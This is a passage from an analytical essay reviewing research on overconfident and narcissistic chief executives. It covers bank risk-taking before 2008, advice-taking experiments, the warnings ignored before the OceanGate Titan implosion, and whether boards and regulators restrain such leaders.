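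That agreement is weaker evidence if the analysts formed their opinions from the same interviews and press releases. An executive whose publicity department constantly mentions him will look self-absorbed to outsiders, whatever he is like in private.

The indicators also correlate only moderately with one another, at 0.29 to 0.48 in the 2011 sample of computer executives. Chatterjee and Hambrick had already dropped one indicator, the count of pronouns in interviews with investors, because it no longer matched the others. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, these interviews became more scripted and chief executives talked about themselves less.

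Pay is the most debatable of the remaining indicators. If a chief executive earns $3 million and his deputy $1 million, the ratio of their pay is three. If the board then hires a stronger deputy for $2 million, the ratio falls to 1.5, although the chief executive's personality hasn't changed. A high ratio might also mean that he has enough power over the board to secure high pay. Researchers have also used the ratio to study traits other than narcissism. Hayward and Hambrick used it in 1997 as a sign of self-importance, and Hill and colleagues tested it as a measure of overconfidence.

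Chatterjee and Hambrick partly answer the objection that the index measures power. In their 2011 sample, executives who chaired the board, had founded the company or owned more of its shares did not score significantly higher. If the index mainly measured power, they should have. The result also gives some reason to doubt that founders are more narcissistic than hired managers, at least in the computer industry. But the index may understate narcissism in founders, because a founder who takes a token salary when he already owns a fifth of the company would score low on pay however vain he was.

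The size of a chief executive's photograph in the annual report can also mislead as a measure of narcissism, because an executive of any temperament may agree to a larger picture after a record year. If he then spends the profits on an acquisition, the larger picture will seem to have predicted it, even though the profits led to both. Chatterjee and Hambrick found no significant link between early improvements in profits and an executive's narcissism score, which makes this error less likely in their data.

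The evidence for signatures is weaker still. Ham, Seybert and Wang used signature size to study chief executives' investment and performance in a 2018 article that Rice Business summarized. But other research, reported by the British Psychological Society, linked larger signatures to narcissism only in women, and most chief executives are men. That research found no link with self-esteem, whereas a psychologist who pioneered the subject concluded in The Independent that signature size reflects self-esteem and awareness of status. He had measured the signatures that one of his teachers wrote in the teacher's own books over more than a decade. They grew sharply in the teacher's last year of college, shrank a little when he started graduate school, and grew again as he finished his doctorate. If signatures change with a person's status, a chief executive's large signature may reflect the position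 rather than narcissism.

*Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports a 2020 survey of directors about the personality of their own companies' chief executives. Directors can judge a chief executive better than outsiders who rely on measurements from annual reports, because they work with the executive and see behavior that the reports leave out. But directors who chose the chief executive, or owe their seats to him, may judge him too kindly.

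### The same average with a wider spread

The finding of wider swings comes from the same index, so the doubts about measurement apply to it too. If the finding is right, the swings matter little to an investor who owns shares in many companies, but a great deal when a company can suffer an irreversible loss.

Suppose a steady company and an erratic one both earn 10 a year on average. Their annual results follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 for the steady company and 20 for the erratic one. A loss of 30 or more is four standard deviations below the average for the steady company and only two for the erratic one. The chance of such a loss in any given year is about 1 in 30,000 for the steady company and 1 in 44 for the erratic one, so the erratic company is about 700 times as likely to have one.

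The exact ratio depends on assuming a bell curve. Real companies have disastrous years more often than the curve implies, so the true ratio would probably be much smaller, but the erratic company would still be in more danger.

The erratic company is also more likely to gain 50 or more. Those good years make up for the bad ones if the company can recover from a loss of 30, but not if that loss means bankruptcy or a fatal accident. Over 20 years, the erratic company has about a 37 percent chance of at least one loss that large, compared with less than 0.1 percent for the steady company.

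Company data can also leave out the worst outcomes. Chatterjee and Hambrick's 2011 sample of computer companies included only chief executives who had lasted at least four years. One who ruined his company in his third year would be excluded, along with the losses he caused. Narcissists who last that long may therefore perform better on average than all the narcissists a board might appoint. We also can't use the profits of computer companies to estimate how often an erratic leader would cause a disaster in an industry where failures can kill people, because the worst that most of these companies could suffer was bankruptcy.

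## Overconfident bank executives before the 2008 crisis

Banks provide better evidence than computer companies about leaders whose mistakes can cause rare but very large losses. A software company's failure mostly hurts its shareholders, lenders and employees, while a large bank's failure can also hurt other banks, taxpayers and people who never did business with it.

### Why bank losses reach other people

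Banks borrow most of the money they lend. At the end of 2006, large American banks had an average of only 6.7 cents of shareholders' money behind each dollar of assets, according to *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010). If such a bank's assets lost 7 percent of their value, its shareholders would have nothing left, and further losses would fall on depositors and other lenders.

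Lenders usually charge risky borrowers more, but depositors have little reason to do so when the government insures their money. Suppose a bank lends out 100, of which 7 belongs to shareholders and 93 to insured depositors. Leaving interest aside, it can make safe loans that pay back exactly 100, or risky loans that are equally likely to pay back 110 or 80. The risky loans lose 5 on average. But shareholders get 17 if those loans go well and nothing if they go badly, an average of 8.5, compared with 7 from the safe loans. If the risky loans go badly, the insurer pays depositors the missing 13, so it loses 6.5 on average.

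A chief executive who knows these odds might choose the risky loans because they are good for shareholders, while an overconfident one might choose them because he thinks they will go badly only one time in ten. Reckless lending before a crisis therefore does not by itself show that bankers were overconfident.

Losses can also spread from bank to bank, as Liu, Le and Thompson explain in *CEO overconfidence and bank systemic risk*. A failing bank may be unable to repay other banks, and if it sells its assets in a hurry, it pushes down the price of similar assets that other banks hold. To stop this in 2008, the American government put public money into banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Of the 98 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, 54 received some.

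### Faster lending and more failures

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*, studied listed American banks from 1994 to 2009, a period that included the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and the worldwide crisis of 2007 to 2009. If chief executives at least twice kept stock options that were more than 100 percent in the money, the researchers classed them as overconfident from the first time they did so.

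Outside the crisis years, banks with overconfident chief executives increased their lending by 14.98 percent a year, 4.60 percentage points more than other banks, according to Lin's summary of the research, *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*. Their real-estate lending grew by 18.06 percent a year, 11.42 points more than at other banks. At those rates, their real-estate loans would more than double in five years, while other banks' would grow by 38 percent. Banks with overconfident chief executives also increased their borrowing faster relative to their market value.

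Many of the loans went bad when a crisis came. In the crisis years, 10.37 percent of the banks with overconfident chief executives failed, compared with 4.17 percent of the others. Banks with overconfident chief executives were also more likely to change their chief executive (25.93 percent against 15.83 percent).

Rising share prices, the usual problem with the option-based measure, could explain part of this. Where house prices were soaring, a bank's lending and share price would probably both rise, and the bank would be hit harder when house prices fell. The failure rates are also based on few cases, since *Confidence and Overconfidence in Banking* (Silipo, Verga and Hlebik, 2017) classifies only 36 banks as overconfident before the crisis.

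Ho and colleagues also found that banks with overconfident chief executives in 1997, which suffered heavy losses the next year, were still likely to have overconfident chief executives before the crisis of 2007. Lin attributes this to a lasting culture of risk-taking at some banks, which leads them to hire such people. If that is right, a bank that dismisses its chief executive after a disaster may hire someone similar. But some banks may have kept the same person, and some may have stayed in regions or kinds of business where share prices rise quickly in a boom.

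### Banks that fell together

A bank in trouble is more dangerous to other banks when they are in trouble too, because they are then too weak to rescue it. Liu and colleagues measured this risk as the average fall in each bank's shares on the stock market's worst 5 percent of days each year. They studied 164 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1994 to 2014.

On those days, the shares of banks without an overconfident chief executive fell by an average of 2.2 percent. Liu and colleagues estimated that an overconfident chief executive added 0.3 percentage points to the fall, making it 13.6 percent larger. They also estimated that such an executive increased the bank's holdings of private mortgage-backed securities by 66 percent, from about 1.1 percent of the bank's assets to 1.8 percent. These securities are bundles of home loans without a guarantee from a government-sponsored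 agency, and they were at the center of the 2008 crisis.

Liu and colleagues compared each bank with itself at other times, so permanent differences in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the results. But a bank might have hired a bolder chief executive because it had already decided to take more risk. The share prices also show only how far a bank's stock fell when the market did, not how much of other banks' losses that bank caused.

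After the crisis, the proportion of chief executives who counted as overconfident fell from 44 percent to 23 percent. Falling share prices probably explain some of this drop. But Liu and colleagues also counted optimistic and pessimistic words in managers' discussion of results in annual reports. The proportion of chief executives whose reports were mostly optimistic fell even more, from 40 percent to 13 percent.

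Lai, Liu and Wang (2023) found in *Déjà Vu* that banks with overconfident chief executives were still more likely to approve mortgages for risky borrowers after the crisis. The effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful and governance was weak. Tighter regulation had reduced the effect but not eliminated it.

### Were the most confident banks the worst?

Silipo and colleagues doubt that a small group of overconfident bankers could have caused the worst financial crisis since 1929. They studied about 10,000 American banks. Because most of these banks have no listed shares, and so no stock options to study, the researchers judged confidence by how much each bank set aside for bad loans, on the theory that a confident banker expects borrowers to repay and sets aside less. They classed the tenth of banks with the lowest reserves relative to loans as overconfident, the tenth with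 the highest as underconfident, and the rest as "mid-confident".

Before 2007, banks run by moderately confident executives increased their lending, borrowing and risk the most, and they suffered the greatest losses in the crash. Silipo and colleagues think this is because very confident bankers hold firm views and react little to news, whereas moderately confident ones grow bolder as good news accumulates during a boom. If this explanation is right, a few arrogant bankers are less dangerous than ordinary ones who become overconfident at the same time.

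But low reserves may also mean that a bank has made safe loans. On average, 0.27 percent of loans were non-performing at the banks classed as overconfident, compared with 0.36 percent at the mid-confident banks and 0.77 percent at the underconfident ones. The banks classed as overconfident also had much more capital relative to their risks than the mid-confident banks did. Some of them were probably cautious lenders, which would help explain why they came through the crash better.

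Silipo and colleagues chose reserves from several possible signs of confidence because reserves best predicted a bank's later risk and performance. That makes reserves useful for forecasting, but it does not show that they reflect a banker's beliefs. The data also exclude investment banks and bank holding companies, so the results may not apply to the large listed institutions in the other studies.

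Silipo and colleagues' claims about the scale of the crisis are better supported. In Liu and colleagues' data, banks with overconfident chief executives lost an average of 37.69 percent of their market value between July 2007 and December 2008, while other banks lost 34.91 percent. When Liu and colleagues measured overconfidence by the language of annual reports, the typical bank with an overconfident chief executive did slightly better than the rest. Overconfidence may help explain why some banks did worse than others, but banks whose chief executives showed no sign of it lost almost as much on average.

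### Mistaken beliefs or bad incentives?

Banks' pay programs may also have led executives to take excessive risks that benefited the executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this the managerial incentives hypothesis.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz used data on 95 large banks to test whether banks got into trouble because their executives had too little at stake. They measured each chief executive's stake as the amount he stood to gain at the end of 2006 if his bank's shares rose by 1 percent. The median was about half a million dollars. If the idea was right, banks whose chief executives had more at stake should have come through the crisis better.

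Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that a one standard deviation increase in the dollar value of a chief executive's stake in their bank was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. They found no clear link when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank, so it is safer to say only that a larger stake did not help. After adjusting for other differences between banks, they also found no clear link between worse returns and large cash bonuses or options that rewarded volatile share prices.

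The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three quarters reported no sales of their shares in 2007 or 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged their holdings. They conclude that the executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders, and that those risks turned out badly.

This is strong evidence that most of them did not see the crash coming. It is weaker evidence that they were overconfident, because someone who judges the odds correctly can still lose a reasonable bet. It also doesn't rule out incentives as an explanation. In the earlier example with insured deposits, a chief executive who owned shares in the bank would gain on average from the risky loans, even though he knew they would go badly half the time. His shares aligned his interests with those of other shareholders, but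 not with the insurer's.

The median chief executive in the sample had more than eight years' pay tied up in his bank's shares and options, which would have given him good reason for caution.

### What executives had already taken out

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of Wall Street's largest investment banks, collapsed in 2008. Each firm's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper from his shares' peak value in early 2007. Several commentators argued that people who lost so much could not have been following their incentives and must have failed to see the risk.

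Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that these losses should be weighed against what the executives had already received. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives received a total of about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from bonuses and share sales, in 2009 dollars. Their holdings at the start of the period had been worth about $800 million and $600 million, respectively. Both groups therefore finished well ahead, while shareholders who held their shares for the whole period lost most of their money. The executives did not have to return any bonuses, although the profits behind them had largely vanished.

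An executive who loses a fortune in a collapse can still have had good financial reason to take the risk. Suppose a risky strategy pays him an extra bonus of 6 every year but carries a 10 percent chance each year of a collapse that costs him 40. His expected loss is 4 a year, less than the bonus, so he comes out ahead on average. If the collapse comes in the eighth year, he loses 40 after collecting 42 in extra bonuses.

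Bebchuk and colleagues showed that the executives could profit from short-term results, but not that this changed their decisions. They acknowledged that executives who saw no danger would have acted the same way whatever their incentives. They also studied only two firms, both of which failed. If executives at banks that survived had cashed out just as much, the practice would do little to explain why these two collapsed.

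Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, sold 12.4 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 10.9 million in 2008, while his counterpart at Bear Stearns, James Cayne, sold 2.7 million and kept 5.7 million. Cayne's bonuses, sales and remaining holdings came to $388 million, not much more than the $360 million his shares had been worth at the start. He acted much more like someone who believed in his bank than someone hurrying to cash out.

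### The mortgage managers' own homes

People's private purchases can reveal what they believe without the influence of a bonus scheme. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at the homes of people who worked in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages and selling them to investors. If they knew house prices were about to crash, they should have sold homes or at least avoided buying more.

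Cheng and colleagues selected 400 mid-level managers, including traders, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold homes.

The mortgage managers were no more likely than the analysts or lawyers to sell in the years before the crash. In 2005, managers who already owned a home bought a second one or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 12 per 100 people, compared with 7 for analysts and 8 for lawyers, although the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply, than in New York. Over the whole decade, the managers' home purchases and sales turned out worse than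 those of either comparison group.

Large bonuses are one possible reason for the purchases. Among the managers who bought homes, average income rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But a mortgage trader who expected a crash should have expected his bonuses to shrink, and should therefore have bought a cheaper home than his current income allowed. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that managers did this, though their income data were patchy. The managers also sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had expected the good years to last.

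These results make it hard to believe that people in the mortgage business generally knew a housing crash was coming and carried on for the money. But the managers were buying homes for themselves, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about loans to poor borrowers elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in other ways. Optimism about house prices is also not the same as overconfidence, and the managers were not chief executives, although many decided which mortgages to buy and at what price.

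Incentives may also have shaped what these people believed. Someone whose bonus depends on selling mortgages has little reason to look hard for problems with them, and may sincerely come to think there are none. Silipo and Verga, in *Banking Behavior*, found that confidence and incentives both increased banks' risk-taking, and that confidence mattered more than incentives before the crisis. But they measured both only indirectly, so that ranking is uncertain.

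Bebchuk and colleagues argue that banks should fix bad incentives whichever cause mattered more in 2008, because incentives could cause the next crisis. Better incentives would not restrain every executive, though. In the example above, a rule that made the executive return past bonuses might raise his loss in a collapse from 40 to 80. If he knew that the chance of a collapse was 10 percent, he would expect to lose 8 a year to gain 6, and he would stop. If he believed the chance was 2 percent, he would expect to lose only 1.6 and would carry on.

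## Whether overconfident leaders disregard warnings

A banker who puts the chance of a collapse at 2 percent might still change course if someone convinced him that it was 10 percent. Someone in or near a company often has a better estimate than the chief executive, but it helps only if it reaches him and he acts on it.

A chief executive may fail to ask for other people's views, receive them but give them no weight, or carry on despite plain evidence that he was wrong. Each failure needs a different remedy. Requiring a second opinion on large decisions helps with an executive who doesn't ask, but not with one who reads the opinion and ignores it. Stopping him requires someone else with the power to reject the decision.

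### Keeping the deal to himself

Merger research that NC State publicized in 2026 offers evidence that overconfident chief executives tend not to ask for input. According to AlphaGalileo's *Overconfident CEOs Are Less Likely to Delegate Responsibility*, Josefy, Smith and Greene examined 3,690 acquisitions by 1,634 chief executives between 2000 and 2019. They counted a chief executive as delegating if press releases or news articles about the deal mentioned anyone below the top executives.

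Forty-one percent of the chief executives were overconfident by an option-based measure. These executives were 10 to 15 percent less likely than average to delegate, and even less likely when they bought a company in an unfamiliar industry or ran a company with many separate businesses, where they probably most needed help.

This fits the low interview ratings for openness to criticism that Kaplan and colleagues found, but press coverage is an uncertain guide to who gave advice. The researchers checked it against official filings and found that people named in the coverage had very likely attended merger meetings, but this doesn't show that people left out of the coverage were absent. A chief executive who likes the credit may consult many specialists without mentioning them.

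### Power and advice

In experiments, researchers can give people good advice and measure how far they move towards it. The usual measure, the weight on the advice, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and settles on 160, the weight on the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

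Someone who knows no more than his adviser should usually move about halfway toward the advice. If the man in the example weighs 165 pounds, the guess was 15 pounds too low and the advice 5 pounds too high, but the halfway figure is only 5 pounds too low. If both had been too low, splitting the difference would have been no worse, on average, than picking one of them at random.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, asked 107 students to estimate three people's weights from photographs, and paid them for accuracy. Each student then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. Afterwards they saw the photographs again, with another person's estimates, which were all within 5 percent of the true weights. Students who had written about having power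 ignored this advice completely in 66 percent of their judgements, compared with 34 percent for those who had written about the supermarket and 26 percent for those who had written about lacking power.

In a second experiment, which used jars of coins, students who recalled having power moved on average 14 percent of the way towards the advice, and those who recalled lacking it moved 63 percent. The researchers told some students that their adviser had practiced ten times and learned from the results. Students who recalled lacking power ignored the advice 9 percent of the time when told this, and 23 percent of the time otherwise. Those who recalled having power ignored it roughly three times in four, whether or not they were told.

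A third experiment suggested that competitiveness was one reason. When the adviser was an expert, students who recalled having power felt more competitive than those who recalled lacking it, but not when the adviser was a novice. In the fourth experiment, powerful students gave experts' advice more weight than novices' after the researchers made them feel cooperative towards their advisers.

These effects are very large for a writing task of a few sentences. Journals have also retracted several of Gino's other papers over concerns about their data, although Gino denies falsifying any. Research by a different team is therefore safer to rely on, and its results are in the same direction.

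*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a study in which 63 students estimated the tuition fees at seven universities. Their first estimates were wrong by about $9,100 on average. The students then saw what they thought were another student's answers, which were in fact the true fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. They moved their estimates 45 percent of the way toward those answers. Someone who started $9,000 off and moved that far would still be off by about $5,000.

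Students who generally felt more powerful moved their estimates less, by about 6 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale. They were more confident in their first estimates, but those estimates were no more accurate than other students'.

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom still had full-time jobs, and asked their coworkers how far each person took others' opinions into account. Those with more power at work took less advice, but the link was weak and became clear only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how good a leader the coworkers thought each person was. In two further experiments, the researchers varied participants' power and again found that having more of it reduced advice-taking. In the second, the more powerful participants also ended up with less accurate answers.

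Most participants in this research were students, and a chief executive who ignores bad advice about tuition fees may listen carefully to advice about his own business. Still, the results give some support to Owen and Davidson's idea that power itself makes leaders overconfident.

### Learning from a missed forecast

In *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again* (2015), Chen, Crossland and Luo used companies' earnings forecasts to test whether overconfident chief executives respond to corrective feedback. Executives can dismiss advice as somebody else's opinion, but errors in their own published forecasts are harder to dismiss.

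Chen and colleagues found that companies with more overconfident chief executives improved their earnings forecasts less after an error. Suppose, for example, that two companies each forecast earnings of $1.20 a share and earn $1.00. If one company's forecast is 5 cents too high the next year and the other's is 20 cents too high again, only the first has learned from its mistake. The researchers explain in INSEAD Knowledge that executives who blame a mistake on outside events are likely to repeat it.

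Hribar and Yang found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to volunteer earnings forecasts, and that their forecasts were more likely to be wrong, according to the University of Iowa (2016). They therefore get more feedback to learn from than their cautious peers do.

Some leaders who seem overconfident may be exaggerating deliberately. A chief executive who wants to support the share price might publish a forecast that he privately thinks is too high, and do it again the next year. But he would lose credibility, which makes this a poor long-term plan. Deliberate exaggeration also cannot explain why the finance chiefs in Boutros and colleagues' survey barely widened their forecast ranges after a miss, because they were predicting the stock market and not their own results.

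### Inventors who carried on

In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) surveyed inventors who had paid for an independent assessment of their invention and been advised to stop. After this advice, 29 percent kept spending money on the invention and 51 percent kept spending time on it.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes Åstebro's research on a Canadian program that assessed inventions. The program's advice was usually right. Only 5 of the 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. Kahneman reports that inventors who carried on after a hopeless grade doubled their earlier losses, on average, before giving up.

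The inventors were more overconfident than the general population, but overconfidence does not seem to explain who carried on. Åstebro and colleagues found that inventors who trusted their own judgement too much were no more likely to persist than the others. Optimists, however, spent 166 percent more than pessimists after being advised to stop. Inventors who had already spent more also went on to spend more, although past spending should have no bearing on the decision.

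Adomdza's *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* also found no significant effect of overconfidence, though optimism and an exaggerated sense of control did have an effect. Measures of general overconfidence may therefore miss what keeps someone going, the belief that this particular project will work. Or so many inventors may be overconfident that the trait does little to distinguish those who stop from those who don't.

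Some of this persistence did little harm. An inventor who spends his evenings in the garage may enjoy the work even if it never makes money, and if he is wrong, he bears most of the loss himself.

### The warnings about Titan

On June 18, 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush. Rush was the co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built and operated the submersible. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes who had warned him and how he responded.

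Submersibles that dive this deep usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. Rush chose a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends because it was lighter, cheaper to transport and big enough for five people. OceanGate never established how many dives such a hull could survive.

In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first Titan and listed 26 components that needed attention. He didn't want anyone to use the vessel until the company had dealt with them. Rush met him the next day for two hours and recorded the conversation. Rush said he had hired the director for his attention to safety, but that the director's views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired the director four days later.

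That March, more than 20 members of the submersible industry signed a draft letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Their professional society decided its rules did not allow it to send the letter, but a draft reached Rush anyway. He called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the society.

In April 2019, an experienced submersible owner joined a test dive to 3,760 meters and heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a worsening flaw, and asked what would make Rush call off further dives. Rush replied that he planned up to five more to collect acoustic data and gain experience.

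One warning did stop Rush, when the director of engineering refused to approve that year's trip to the Titanic and forced him to schedule more tests. Before the trip could go ahead, a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the submersible's first hull, which never went to the Titanic. OceanGate called off the expedition, told customers that the support ship had withdrawn, and fired the director of engineering in July.

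OceanGate then built a second carbon-fiber hull and began taking paying customers to the wreck in 2021. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, counting those made with the first hull. Afterwards, the sensors recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure. The hull had also become much noisier than in 2021. Rush had often said that new noises from a hull that had gone quiet would give ample warning of danger, so he had reason to stop even by his own rule.

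A contractor passed on customers' concerns about the bang and her own about the navigation system. An OceanGate director told her she had a bad attitude, and the company sent her home early. The director of engineering, whose predecessor had blocked the 2019 expedition, left in early 2023 because he thought OceanGate was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him, and Titan later imploded on its 88th dive.

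Rush heard most of these warnings and carried on. He also fired people who spoke up, which made him less likely to hear later warnings. The U.S. Coast Guard found that employees feared that raising concerns would hurt their careers.

It is harder to say how much of this was overconfidence. The Coast Guard blames financial and operational pressures as well as Rush's overconfidence in the design. He had advanced the company $1.85 million in the year before the accident, and some customers had paid years ahead for a dive. He might have taken the risk to save his business even if he knew how large it was. But Rush piloted Titan himself, which would be a strange choice if he thought the hull was likely to fail. Even so, he had hidden the crack in the first hull from his customers.

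### The checks that were missing

The most obvious missing check was review by a classification society, an independent body that examines a vessel's design and construction against technical standards. OceanGate had used one for its first submersible but not for Titan, because Rush thought classification societies held back innovation. No country had registered or inspected Titan either.

American rules require an inspection certificate for any submersible that carries a paying passenger. Coast Guard officers blocked OceanGate's plans to carry paying passengers in another submersible. The company then called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", although they paid up to $250,000 each. It took Titan to the wreck, which lies in international waters. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*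 (2026), Canada's transport department knew that Titan was operating from a Canadian port but not that it was unregistered, and did not oversee it.

The authorities had one early chance to intervene. After OceanGate fired its director of marine operations in 2018, he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that handles such complaints. The investigator had a large backlog and never started work on the case. He emailed the Coast Guard about it, but the message did not arrive. OceanGate sued the former director, and the legal fight wore him down until he withdrew his complaint that December. The Coast Guard thinks early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its trips to the Titanic.

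OceanGate's board had six members at the time of the accident, but Rush largely controlled what they heard. One member, a retired Coast Guard admiral, could not recall any director ever objecting at a meeting. The admiral had repeatedly told Rush that he himself had no expertise in marine safety regulation, and he still regarded Rush as a hero. Directors like this are unlikely to restrain a founder, even one who lacks voting control.

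OceanGate's customers had agreed to take a risk, but the company misled them about how large the risk was. Its dive count included 49 dives by the first hull, which had been scrapped. The second hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before it took passengers to a wreck 3,800 meters down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) also found that OceanGate had misread its sensor data and that American regulation of such vessels was inadequate. The NTSB and the Coast Guard collected much of the evidence together, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

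### When ignoring advice pays

Like AOL's merger with Time Warner, OceanGate is well known because it failed. One disaster cannot show how often overconfident founders ignore warnings, how often the warnings are right, or whether a more modest founder would have listened.

Stories of founders who succeeded after ignoring warnings are no better as evidence than stories of disaster. Founders often argue that ignoring warnings can help a founder succeed, and Budd (2023), writing about why start-ups carry on too long, says that successful founders need a strong belief in their vision and the ability to ignore naysayers. Suppose experts advise 100 founders to stop, all of them carry on, and 95 fail. The five who succeed can truthfully say that they ignored the experts, even though the experts were right in 95 of the 100 cases.

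Continuing despite the warnings might still have been sensible. If 100 founders each invest $1 million and five build companies worth $30 million each, the group spends $100 million and gets back $150 million. As with risky research projects, harm to people outside the companies could outweigh that gain, but the founders would still have no financial reason to heed the warnings.

What a warning is based on also matters. An adviser who says that nobody will buy a product is guessing about customers, whom the founder may know better. The readings from Titan's hull, by contrast, were measurements that OceanGate could have paid an outside engineer to plot against depth before the next dive. The plot would have shown that the hull had changed.

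## Whether boards and regulators restrain overconfident chief executives

Stockton Rush ignored most of the warnings about Titan, but in 2019 he scheduled more tests because his director of engineering refused to approve that year's trip. Boards and regulators can have the same kind of power when a chief executive needs their consent, even if he thinks their objections are foolish.

An independent adviser can give an overconfident executive a second estimate of the odds, which may lower his own. A waiting period allows time for bad news to arrive before the company spends the money. A cap on borrowing, or on the size of the deals he can approve alone, works even if he never changes his mind.

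Giving an overconfident chief executive more shares or options does not restrain him. Suppose he wrongly expects a project to earn the company $20 million. With 1 percent of the shares, he expects to make $200,000 himself, and with 5 percent he expects to make $1 million, so the larger stake gives him five times as much financial incentive to approve the project.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an experiment

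A board's effect is hard to measure because companies usually choose their own directors. A company that appoints independent directors may already be better run than one that fills its board with the chief executive's colleagues.

In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new listing rules at the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq removed part of that choice by requiring companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, treated the new rules as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some companies much more than others.

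An earlier version by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, used about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012 and measured confidence mainly by the value of unexercised options. Before the new rules, more confident chief executives spent more on plant and equipment than others in their industry, but about three quarters of this difference disappeared afterwards. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the difference shrank by just over 60 percent.

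The companies of confident chief executives also became less risky, judging by their share prices, and paid higher dividends. Before 2002, investors seemed to put a lower value on research spending if the chief executive was confident, but not afterwards. Before the new rules, confidence had no clear link with profits and little link with market value, but afterwards companies with more confident chief executives did better on both. Their acquisitions turned out better in the longer term, although share price returns when the deals were announced did not clearly change.

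Banerjee and colleagues found little of the improvement at companies that had already met the main requirements in every year from 1998 to 2001, as would be expected if better boards caused it. The exceptions were that one measure of risk fell at these companies too, and dividends rose in most of the comparisons, perhaps because of a tax cut. The least confident chief executives also did not change in the way the overconfident ones did.

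Two problems weaken this comparison. Only about 7,500 company-years had the necessary data on boards, and a smaller sample is more likely to miss a real effect. The new rules also followed the collapse of the internet boom. Before the crash, the executives with the most valuable options often ran companies whose shares had soared, and some of those companies would have cut their spending even without the new rules. But the results were similar when the researchers followed only companies present throughout 1998 to 2006, and when they measured confidence by press descriptions.

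### Real improvement or better-looking accounts?

The accounting researchers Tien-Shih Hsieh, Jean Bedard and Karla Johnstone doubt that all of the improvement in profits was real. Johnstone explains why in *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015).

A company can raise its reported profit without improving its business. If it expects customers to default on 5 million dollars of what they owe but sets aside only 3 million, it reports 2 million more profit this year but receives no extra cash. It can also postpone a 2 million dollar advertising campaign, which saves cash now but may reduce sales later.

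Using data from 1991 to 2009, Hsieh and colleagues found that overconfident chief executives were more likely than their peers to raise profits through accounting estimates after the new rules. Their companies also spent unusually little on items that managers can easily cut. However, their earlier tendency to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts disappeared after the rules.

Banerjee and colleagues found lower selling and administrative costs after 2002 and took them as a sign of restraint. A chief executive who cut the same costs to reach a profit target would produce the same figures. The objection therefore weakens the evidence on profits, and perhaps on market value if investors took the profits at face value. It explains much less well why these companies bought less plant and equipment and became less risky.

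### Boards that turn down deals

In *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?*, Kolasinski and Li (2013) studied acquisitions. They measured overconfidence by chief executives' purchases of their own company's shares rather than by their options. A chief executive counted as overconfident for up to two years before a purchase if the shares then returned less over six months than those of companies of similar size. They called a board strong if it had four to twelve members, most of them outsiders.

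The 2011 draft by Kolasinski and Li, *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, reports that overconfidence multiplied the odds of making an acquisition by 1.5 under a weak board but by only 1.11 under a strong one. For acquisitions in other industries, the figures were 2.24 and 1.49. Having a majority of outsiders had no clear effect when boards of all sizes were counted, so it may matter that the board is small enough for its members to act together.

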